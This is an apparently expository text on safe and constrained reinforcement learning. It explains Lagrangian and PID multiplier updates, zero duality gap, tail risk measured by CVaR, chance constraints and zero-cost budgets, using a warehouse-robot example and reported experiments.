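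If the algorithm moved the multiplier $\lambda$ straight to its best value, $\lambda$ would jump between two extremes, even with perfect cost estimates. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with cost $c$ and budget $d$, the best $\lambda$ minimises $\lambda(d-c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. The minimum is therefore at zero when the cost is under budget and at the highest permitted value when it is over.

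The most widely used version, PPO-Lagrangian, updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe two refinements in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They train separate predictors for future reward and future cost, because $\lambda$ may change rapidly and a single predictor of the penalised reward would go out of date whenever it changed. They also divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't produce huge changes to the policy.

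### The zero duality gap

The method makes sense only if a suitable price exists. In the two-aisle warehouse, a narrow trip at price $\lambda$ is worth $3 - 0.2\lambda$ and a wide one is worth 2, so

$$g(\lambda) = 40 \max(3 - 0.2\lambda,\; 2) + 2\lambda.$$

The value of $g$ is 120 when the multiplier is 0, 102 at 3, 90 at 5 and 94 at 7. The lowest value, 90, equals the return of the best policy within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $g$ and the best return within the budget, so here it is zero.

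Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Convex problems usually have a zero gap, but the standard theorem doesn't apply here because return is not a concave function of the policy.

They prove this by studying how the best achievable return changes with the budget. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so for the best policies at any two budgets, there is a single policy whose occupancy is halfway between theirs. Its cost and return are also halfway between theirs. The best return at the midpoint budget is therefore at least the average of the best returns at the two budgets, which makes the curve of return against budget concave. Under Slater's condition, a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the duality gap is zero.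 In the warehouse, the curve is $80 + 5d$ up to a budget of eight scrapes and flat at 120 beyond it. Below eight, the slope of 5 is the correct Lagrange multiplier, because each additional permitted scrape raises the best return by 5.

Slater's condition requires some policy to be strictly within the budget. It keeps the price finite. If $\bar\pi$ is such a policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the budget and $\lambda^*$ is the best price, then

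$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)}.$$

With the always-wide policy as $\bar\pi$, the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier is $(90-80)/(2-0) = 5$. If the robot's safest policy averaged 1.9 scrapes, the denominator would be 0.1 instead of 2, and the bound would be twenty times as high for the same difference in reward. A budget of zero fails the condition because no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

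The result also depends on the kind of problem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the proof fails if only deterministic policies are allowed, and establishes the result for them only under an extra assumption. In the warehouse, the best deterministic policy within the budget earns 80 and the minimum of $g$ is 90, so the gap is 10. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with uncertain transition probabilities in which the gap is positive, and shows that the gap is zero without that uncertainty. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) reports that problems with several agents can also have a positive gap.

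### Why a trained network may still miss the budget

Zero duality gap concerns the best return over all possible policies. It may not apply to a neural network trained for a limited time, for several reasons.

The network may be unable to represent the best policy. Paternain and colleagues show that this loss is bounded. Suppose that for any policy the network can come within $\varepsilon$ of its action probabilities, adding up the differences over actions in the worst state. The lowest value of the dual function is then at most

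$$\left(B_0 + \lambda_\varepsilon B\right)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

below the true optimum, where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost per step, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the best price for a slightly stricter budget. With both bounds at 1, a price of 5, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 6, when the highest conceivable return is 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use aren't this flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot that should pass a pillar on the left a quarter of the time and on the right otherwise cannot express that with a single bell curve, whose peak may point straight at the pillar.

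Training may also fail to find the best policy for a given penalty weight. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes that for every penalty weight, the learning algorithm comes within some $\delta$ of the highest penalised return. For a large network trained by gradient steps, nobody can check this. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact planner found the best route for each penalty weight, the duality gap practically vanished. With a single gradient step per penalty weight, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. With a very coarse representation of the map, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

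The most awkward problem remains even with a perfect network and perfect training. With a Lagrange multiplier of 5, narrow and wide trips in the warehouse both have a penalised reward of exactly 2. Every policy therefore maximises the penalised reward, so the correct multiplier doesn't single out the policy that goes narrow a quarter of the time. A robot that always goes narrow has a Lagrangian value of $120 - 5 \times (8 - 2) = 90$, the correct optimum, but scrapes four times as often as the budget allows.

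In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a monitoring task whose best policy must randomise to show that this difficulty is general. They argue that it is probably widespread, because for any fixed penalty weight on the cost, at least one deterministic policy is among the best. If the constrained problem requires randomness, the right weight must therefore leave several policies tied for best.

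The algorithm instead alternates between going narrow and going wide. When the penalty per scrape is below 5, the robot always goes narrow and exceeds the budget by six scrapes, which raises the penalty by 0.06 per shift at a step size of 0.01. When the penalty is above 5, the robot always goes wide and stays two scrapes under budget, which lowers the penalty by 0.02 per shift. There are therefore three wide shifts for each narrow one, and the long-run average is exactly the budget of two scrapes per shift. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the penalty keeps updating and the agent always follows a best policy for the current penalty, the long-run average meets the constraint with probability one and the return is close to optimal. But any individual policy along the way may be bad, so an engineer cannot stop training at some point and deploy the latest one.

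An ordinary training loop has to relearn its behaviour each time the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on a constraint, crosses the threshold where the best behaviour changes. In one reported run, the policy switched about 8,000 iterations late. One remedy is to make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier after training. In a simulation of this method with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs spent the required share of time in each region.

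Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, criticize the theory of such training loops for the same reason. Its guarantees typically hold for a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. The engineer would have to store every version of the network, and the one drawn may be well over the cost limit. Lu and colleagues instead prove guarantees for the final policy by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. In the warehouse, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 per trip would make the switch between aisles gradual, and a penalty of about 5.55 would produce one narrow trip in four. Their single-loop algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so ten times the accuracy takes roughly 3,000 times as many evaluations. The proof covers policies stored as tables and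 policies built from fixed features, but not deep networks.

### Oscillation and the PID correction

In practice a network changes gradually rather than switching abruptly between aisles, but its cost still tends to swing around the budget. Stooke and colleagues explain why by treating the penalty weight as a controller, like a thermostat. The standard update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The weight keeps rising while cost is above budget, so it peaks just as cost comes down to the budget. The high weight then pushes cost well below the budget, and the weight drifts down until cost exceeds the budget again. The weight and the cost end up a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Convergence proofs usually make the weight change more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many over-budget policies before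 the penalty takes full effect.

Stooke and colleagues replace the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool of control engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\right).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current violation and $I$ is the running sum of violations, floored at zero. The derivative term $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if cost fell. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary method.

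Suppose the budget is again 25, with $K_I = 0.01$, $K_P = 0.02$, no derivative term and a running sum of 100. A batch with a cost of 60 raises the sum to 135, so the integral part of the Lagrange multiplier is 1.35. The proportional part adds 0.70, for a total of 2.05. If the next batch has a cost of exactly 25, the proportional part disappears and the multiplier drops to 1.35, whereas under the ordinary method it would still be at its peak. A derivative term would raise the multiplier if cost jumped from 10 to 20, before the agent had exceeded the budget.

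Stooke and colleagues tested adding proportional and derivative terms to the Lagrange multiplier update in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that incur cost when they touch hazards. With the ordinary update, cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. A larger step size removed the cost oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered returns. The proportional term damped the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of step sizes, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

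They also addressed the scale of rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct penalty weight on cost ten times larger, so the step size used to update that weight becomes far too small. Rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Other results are less favourable to PID. In *Saute RL* (2022), its performance did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both the ordinary and the PID update as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that instability gets worse when a network sets a separate Lagrange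 multiplier for each state, partly because the network also raises the multiplier in safe states near a hazard.

### How sensitive is the result to the price?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO-Lagrangian 2,480 times on eight simulated tasks, four involving navigation and four involving moving fast under a speed limit. They trained agents with the Lagrange multiplier fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit with multipliers adjusted during training by the ordinary update and by PID, using ten training runs per setting.

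The right Lagrange multiplier varied widely, even with the rescaling of Stooke and colleagues. For a budget of 25, it was 0.73 on a box-pushing task and 4.33 on a button-pressing task. When the budget fell to 10, the multiplier for the button task rose to 7.95. A designer therefore can't reuse a multiplier for a different task, or even for a different budget on the same task.

Neither update rule was consistently better. The results below are averages over the last 5% of training, with return first and cost second:

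| Task and budget | Best fixed price | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Reach goals, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Drive in circles, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Hopping robot, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |

Across all 16 combinations of task and budget, average cost exceeded the budget in four cases with the ordinary update and in seven with PID. The ordinary update exceeded the budget only slightly, at worst averaging 27.8 against a budget of 25. PID's worst result was the average of 27.5 against a budget of 10 shown in the table. This is weak evidence against PID, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration. Its proportional coefficient was 0.0001, where Stooke and colleagues had used 0.25 and 1, and its integral coefficient was 1/350 of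 the ordinary update's step size. The two studies scaled gradients differently, so their coefficients are hard to compare exactly, but coefficients this small may have made the controller respond too slowly.

The fixed penalty weight exceeded the cost limit just as often, in seven cases. It could also keep the agent far below the limit, as in the circle task, where the agent incurred less than a fifth of the allowed cost. Spoor and colleagues report that results that missed the limit still came close to the best trade-off they had found between return and cost.

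Cost also varied between training runs. On the button task with a budget of 25, PID averaged 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4. If the runs were spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them ended over budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, since Lagrangian methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design". That seems sensible. Engineers can also measure the cost of the specific policy they plan to release over many fresh episodes beforehand.

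### The guarantee after convergence

If training converges to a policy that satisfies $J_C(\pi) \le d$, that policy's average cost over many episodes will be within the budget as long as the environment stays the same. Any single episode can still exceed the budget.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in many individual episodes. The best policy in the warehouse takes the narrow route a quarter of the time and averages exactly two scrapes per shift. If each trip causes at most one scrape, independently of the others, about 32% of shifts will have more than two. In the driving task of *Saute RL*, the PID agent's average cost over training was 13.7, but one episode in ten cost 48 or more.

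A designer can use the budget to limit how often something happens. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, limit the time an agent spends outside a chosen set of states. If every step outside the set costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the expected number of such steps per episode is at most 0.01, so the probability that any occur is at most 1%. The method still requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, which is Slater's condition again. If each episode is a work shift and leaving the set means injuring someone, a robot that meets this limit may still injure someone in one shift out of a hundred, and the method does not intervene during the shift to prevent it.

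## Can a limit on expected cost rule out a catastrophe?

A positive budget makes catastrophes rarer but still permits them. Suppose injuring a worker has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and a robot's budget is 0.001 per shift. The probability of an injury in any one shift is then at most one in a thousand, but over a million shifts the budget allows an expected 1,000 injuries. A company with 100 robots, each working three shifts a day, would get through a million shifts in about nine years, so the budget would allow an average of about one injury every three days.

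Raising the cost of an injury does nothing that lowering the budget wouldn't do. An injury that costs 1,000 against a budget of 1 is the same constraint as one that costs 1 against a budget of 0.001. The size of the cost matters only when one budget covers several kinds of harm, and then allowance meant for minor harms can go to injuries. If a scrape costs 1, an injury costs 1,000 and the budget is 2 per shift, a robot that never scrapes a shelf can injure someone in one shift out of 500 and still be within budget. Injuries therefore need their own cost and budget.

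The company can lower the budget to one in a million, but it will struggle to check that the robot complies. After 3,000 shifts without an injury, the company can be 95% confident that the probability of an injury is below about one in a thousand per shift. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million shifts without an injury.

### Discounting makes late catastrophes cheap

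These figures assume that an injury adds 1 to the cost whenever it happens. If an algorithm discounts cost, later injuries add less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. A policy that injures someone at step 500 with probability $p$ then has an expected cost of $0.0066\,p$, so a budget of 0.001 allows $p$ to be as high as 15%. From step 688 onwards, an injury adds less than 0.001, so the budget allows a policy that is certain to cause one.

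Paternain and colleagues show that limiting the expected discounted cost to $\gamma^T \delta$ is enough to keep the probability of leaving the safe states below $\delta$ up to step $T$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, that limit is 0.0000066, about 150 times stricter than the plain budget of 0.001. The guarantee does not cover anything the robot does after step 500.

Mestres and colleagues treat episodes of a fixed length, numbered from step 0 to step $T$. They allow a cost of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step and discount this allowance along with the cost. Without discounting, a policy within this limit fails in at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. With discounting, the bound grows by the factor

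$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The humanoid robot in their experiments chose 50 actions a second in ten-second episodes. Over those 500 steps, the factor $\kappa(\gamma)$ is about 1.3 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and about 30 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which turns a 1% target into a 30% bound. Mestres and colleagues discounted anyway because the robots learned better that way. A designer can restore the original bound by dividing the allowance by $\kappa(\gamma)$, but the resulting policy will be more cautious.

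### The worst tenth of episodes

An average also leaves out how harm is spread over episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but the cost in each of those ten episodes is four times the budget.

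To measure this they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. In the example, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is within the budget.

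The experiments tested five standard expected-cost algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, in which a small robot has to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. Three of the algorithms add a Lagrange multiplier to the common learning methods PPO, TRPO and SAC. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each policy update. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, each violation incurred a cost of 1 per step, and the cost limit was 25. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes with new layouts.

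| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
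| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

No policy stayed within the cost budget in its worst tenth of episodes, where costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest, 455 over 1,000 steps, amounts to nearly one violation every two steps.

Only one row of this table fits the paper's title, though. CPO averaged 19, within the budget, while its worst tenth averaged 139. The other eight rows exceed the budget even on average, so in those cases training missed its target. Part of the excess may come from the test, in which the robots always took the policy's mean action instead of sampling from the policy as they had in training. A policy that relies on randomness to meet its budget can incur a higher cost without it. Another task, PointPush1, has clearer examples.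 SAC-Lagrangian averaged 8 there, with a worst tenth of 76, and a method developed by Tetteh and Fleming averaged 20, with a worst tenth of 204.

### Stricter training, with mixed results

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail down with stronger constraints. They tested four kinds in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- The agent learns to predict whether it will violate the constraint later. It pursues reward where it expects to stay safe and reduces the danger elsewhere, or pays a penalty based on the prediction.
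- The agent's state includes the share of the budget it has left, and the agent earns a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- The Lagrange multiplier responds to the costliest of the last ten training episodes, or to their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- The agent predicts the whole distribution of future cost for each action and pays a penalty on the upper end of it.

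All four kinds of penalty failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tested two of the kinds, that cost was between 200 and 420. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also penalizes doing the task. That would explain the lost return, but not why robots that achieved nothing still had such high costs. A robot that stayed put would presumably have touched few hazards, so training seems to have failed to find even that simple policy.

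The results were quite different for simulated robots that run or hop under a speed limit, where each step over the limit costs 1. On two of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the ordinary SAC-Lagrangian method had worst tenths of 597 and 97. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a CVaR penalty with exploration that favours promising but uncertain actions. It lowered the worst tenth to an average of 0 on HalfCheetah and 1 on Hopper, and kept it within the budget of 25 in every training run.

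A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of CVaR was just as safe and earned a higher return on Hopper, so the CVaR penalty doesn't explain OQ-SAC's safety. Training SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25 also produced a tail-safe policy on each task. PPO-Lagrangian produced one on Hopper with a budget of 5, but not on HalfCheetah with any budget that Tetteh and Fleming tried. They ran this comparison of budgets only once per setting.

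Their explanation is that a method can control the tail of the cost distribution only on tasks where the agent can reliably have episodes that are both safe and productive. A running robot can nearly always slow down a little and still cover ground. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes, but it combined a high return with a safe cost in only 7% of PointButton1 episodes. Across the eight tasks, however, every success was in running or hopping and every failure was in navigation, so something else about navigation could be responsible.

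A small follow-up varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four, eight and sixteen hazards, the worst tenth of episodes had average costs of 41, 82, 177 and 397. With two hazards the average was 116, higher than with four, even though 94 of the 100 episodes stayed within the budget of 25. The six episodes that exceeded the budget must have averaged at least about 177, because the other four of the worst ten cost no more than 25 each. A policy can therefore keep most episodes within budget and still have a few with very high costs.

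### A budget of zero

An expected-cost limit rules out catastrophes only when the budget is zero, which is also the only case where it coincides with an almost-sure constraint. Discounting then doesn't matter in principle, because any chance of an injury makes the expected cost positive, even if an injury at step 500 counts for only 0.0066.

Castellano and colleagues show that the constraint now amounts to a list of forbidden actions. They start from the more general case in which the agent may do a few units of damage per run. For each state $s$ and action $a$, they define $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest allowance that the agent must still have in order to take the action and be certain of never overspending. It satisfies

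$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}}\left[\,\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move from $s$ to $s'$ can do damage and 0 otherwise. A policy meets the constraint exactly when it never takes an action that needs more than the agent has left. If the allowance is zero, the permitted actions are those with $k_*(s,a) = 0$.

This is the shield's backward computation in different notation. The maximum over possible outcomes represents the opponent choosing the worst outcome, and the minimum over next actions represents the agent choosing its safest action. This computation also depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. In the drone's grid, every action that Könighofer and colleagues considered in cell 4A could crash the drone into a building, so a drone there needs an allowance of at least one crash, and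 a drone with no allowance must keep out of 4A.

With a budget of zero, an expected-cost limit and a perfect shield permit exactly the same policies. But a shield removes the forbidden actions, while an expected-cost method has to penalize them to discourage the agent from choosing them.

### How high the price has to go

Suppose the robot makes a single choice. It can wait, which is safe and earns nothing, or drive on, which earns $R$ but injures someone with probability $q$. With a Lagrange multiplier of $\lambda$, driving on is worth $R - \lambda q$, so the robot prefers to wait only if

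$$\lambda \ge \frac{R}{q}.$$

For $R = 1$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, the multiplier has to be at least a million. At 999,999, driving on is worth 0.000001 more than waiting, so the robot always drives on. Spoor and colleagues searched between 0.1 and 10 for the best multipliers on their eight tasks.

When the budget is positive, Slater's condition limits the multiplier to a difference in reward divided by the margin by which a safer policy's expected cost falls below the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the largest available margin the Slater constant and assumes a positive budget. Expected cost can't be negative, so the margin is never larger than the budget. With a budget of 0.001 and a reward difference of 10, the limit is at least 10,000. With a budget of zero, the margin is also zero and there is no limit.

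Learning guarantees weaken as the margin shrinks. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the bounds on lost reward and constraint violation are both inversely proportional to the margin. If the safest policy has an expected cost of zero, cutting the budget to a tenth therefore makes both bounds at least ten times as loose.

A finite MDP still has a finite multiplier that works, provided that some policy is safe. Let $J_0$ be the best return of any policy with zero cost. The multiplier is large enough if

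$$\lambda \ge \frac{J(\pi) - J_0}{J_C(\pi)}$$

for every deterministic policy $\pi$ whose cost $J_C(\pi)$ is above zero. There are finitely many such policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite. This is an instance of a general fact about linear programs, which have finite optimal prices without any need for Slater's condition. The price may be enormous, however, and to calculate it the engineers would have to know the smallest probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve short of zero.

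A zero budget is in one respect easier to handle than a positive one. In the two-aisle warehouse with a budget of two scrapes, the correct multiplier left all policies tied, and the robot had to randomise. In theory, with a budget of zero, any multiplier above the threshold, however large, makes the safe policies strictly better than the unsafe ones, and one of the best policies is deterministic.

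With continuous actions, even a very large multiplier may not rule out a catastrophe. Suppose the robot chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $v$, and injures someone with probability $v^2$. The penalised reward $v - \lambda v^2$ is highest at $v = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is above zero for every finite $\lambda$, so no finite multiplier makes the robot stop. A multiplier of 1,000, for example, slows it to 0.0005 and cuts the probability of an injury to one in four million.

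When the budget is zero, the usual update can never lower the multiplier, because cost cannot fall below the budget. It raises the multiplier only after training has produced another catastrophe.

### What a learner can guarantee without a margin

Designers can make sure that a learned policy meets a limit without any violation by training it for a slightly stricter limit, so that small errors don't push it over the real one. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, do this for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. If some policy stays below the limit by some margin and the data cover the best policy well enough, their algorithm will, with high probability, return a policy that doesn't violate the limit and has close to the best return.

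They also prove that the room to spare is necessary. Without it, every algorithm has some problem with a single constraint on which its expected violation is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \sqrt{\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}}\right\},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded samples, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. Four times as much data halves this bound, and no finite amount brings it to zero.

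A budget of zero leaves no room for a stricter limit, so the theorem suggests that ruling out catastrophes is hard, though it doesn't apply directly. The quantity that Chen and colleagues constrain can be positive or negative at each step, so good steps can make up for bad ones, but nothing makes up for an injury. A simple argument still leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose one of two aisles is perfectly safe, and in the other the robot injures someone on one trip in $N$. After $N$ recorded trips through each, there is a 37% chance that the record contains no injury and so doesn't show which aisle is dangerous. Whatever rule the robot then follows, there is at least one arrangement of the two aisles in which it picks the dangerous one at least half the time. Its expected number of injuries per trip in that arrangement is at least $0.18/N$. More data makes this number smaller, but only knowledge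 from outside the data, such as a shield's model if it is correct, can make it zero.

Other results bound the total violation while an agent learns over $T$ episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs no margin and keeps the total violation to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the costs come from a fixed distribution. The total counts only episodes whose expected cost is over the limit, so episodes under the limit do not offset them. An earlier algorithm guaranteed only $T^{3/4}$ without a margin. For a million episodes, these rates come to 1,000 and about 32,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the size of the problem. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) proves nearly the same rate, $\sqrt{T}\log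 T$, for simpler problems without states.

With a budget of zero and a cost of 1 per injury, the total violation is the expected number of injuries. The average per episode falls towards zero as learning continues, but the bound on the total keeps rising, which is acceptable for scrapes but not for injuries.

An algorithm can avoid violations altogether if it already has a policy that clears the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode by falling back on such a policy often enough. If the known policy costs $\beta$, the worst possible episode costs $L$ and the limit is $\alpha$, the algorithm uses the known policy in the first episode with a probability $\lambda_0$ that satisfies

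$$\lambda_0\,\beta + (1-\lambda_0)\,L \le \alpha.$$

Suppose a robot knows a route with no scrapes, could scrape at most 40 times on any other route, and has a budget of two scrapes. It can set $\lambda_0$ to 0.95 and try something new with a probability of one in 20. With a budget of zero, $\lambda_0$ has to be 1, so the robot repeats the route it knows and learns nothing about any other.

### Requirements between an average and a guarantee

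Designers who find an average too loose and an almost-sure constraint too strict have several options in between. Consider four policies under a limit of 25:

| Cost of an episode | Average | Worst tenth (CVaR) | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24 | 24 | 24 | None |
| 60 in 3% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1.8 | 18 | 3% |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

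All four policies meet a limit on the average. Only those in the top two rows meet the same limit on CVaR, and only the one that always costs 24 meets it in every episode. In general, a cost that never exceeds $d$ has a CVaR of at most $d$, and a CVaR of at most $d$ means an average of at most $d$. Neither implication works in reverse. A CVaR limit also keeps the share of episodes over $d$ below $\alpha$.

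A chance constraint limits how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 25. A policy that exceeds 25 in only 1% of episodes meets the constraint even if each of those episodes costs 1,000, while a policy that costs 100 in 10% of episodes violates it.

CVaR adds almost nothing when a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If the cost is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is below $\alpha$, then the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contains every catastrophe and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ equals $p/\alpha$. Requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le 0.001$ is therefore the same as requiring $p \le 0.0001$, which is an ordinary limit of 0.0001 on expected cost. CVaR is useful for failures that vary in size, such as when a robot scrapes two shelves in one shift and forty in another.

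For catastrophes, the natural chance constraint requires the probability that the agent enters a failure state at any time during a run to be at most $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit of $\delta$ on the expected number of steps in failure states is a conservative approximation of this constraint. Every policy within the cost limit also meets the chance constraint, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the expected number of failures. But the cost limit also excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint. For example, a policy that spends ten steps in a failure state in 1% of its runs meets a chance constraint of 1%, but its expected cost is 0.1, ten times the corresponding limit of 0.01. The two requirements are the same if the first failure ends the run.

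A limit on the probability of failure at each step is much weaker than the same limit on a whole run. A robot that is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 500 steps has a 39% chance of failing at some point, if the steps are independent. Paternain and colleagues therefore divide the failure probability they allow for a whole run by the number of steps, and use the result to limit the average failure probability per step. Their theorem assumes that some policy is far safer than the target. For 500 steps and a target of 1%, the average failure probability per step must be at most 0.002%. A policy that fails in at most one run out of 50,000 meets this limit even if every run that fails spends all 500 steps in failure states.

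An algorithm could also use the chance constraint directly, by assigning each run a single cost if it failed at any point. Mestres and colleagues tried this and found that learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They instead trained their robots with a cost per step, chosen so that limiting it implied the chance constraint up to the discounting error. This formulation is not equivalent to the chance constraint and is somewhat more cautious.

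Limits on the CVaR, probability or expected number of catastrophes are equivalent when the limit is zero. Each then requires the agent to avoid catastrophes with probability one, and they differ only in how easily an algorithm can work with them.

### Carrying the budget in the state

Wachi and colleagues show that total cost stays within a budget on every run exactly when the agent never incurs more cost in one step than remains in the budget. An almost-sure budget is therefore a special case of an almost-sure constraint on single steps, with a limit that changes during the run. They state a matching result for expected costs, but there the limit at each step is the average budget remaining under the policy, so a designer can't specify it before knowing the policy.

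Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build a learning method on this rule. They add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the agent's state, starting from $z_0 = d$ and updating it by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. With $\gamma_c = 1$, which they use in their experiments, this is plain subtraction. As long as $z_t$ is not negative, the agent earns its normal reward. Once it has overspent, it pays a penalty of $n$ at every step instead. The change affects only the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent.

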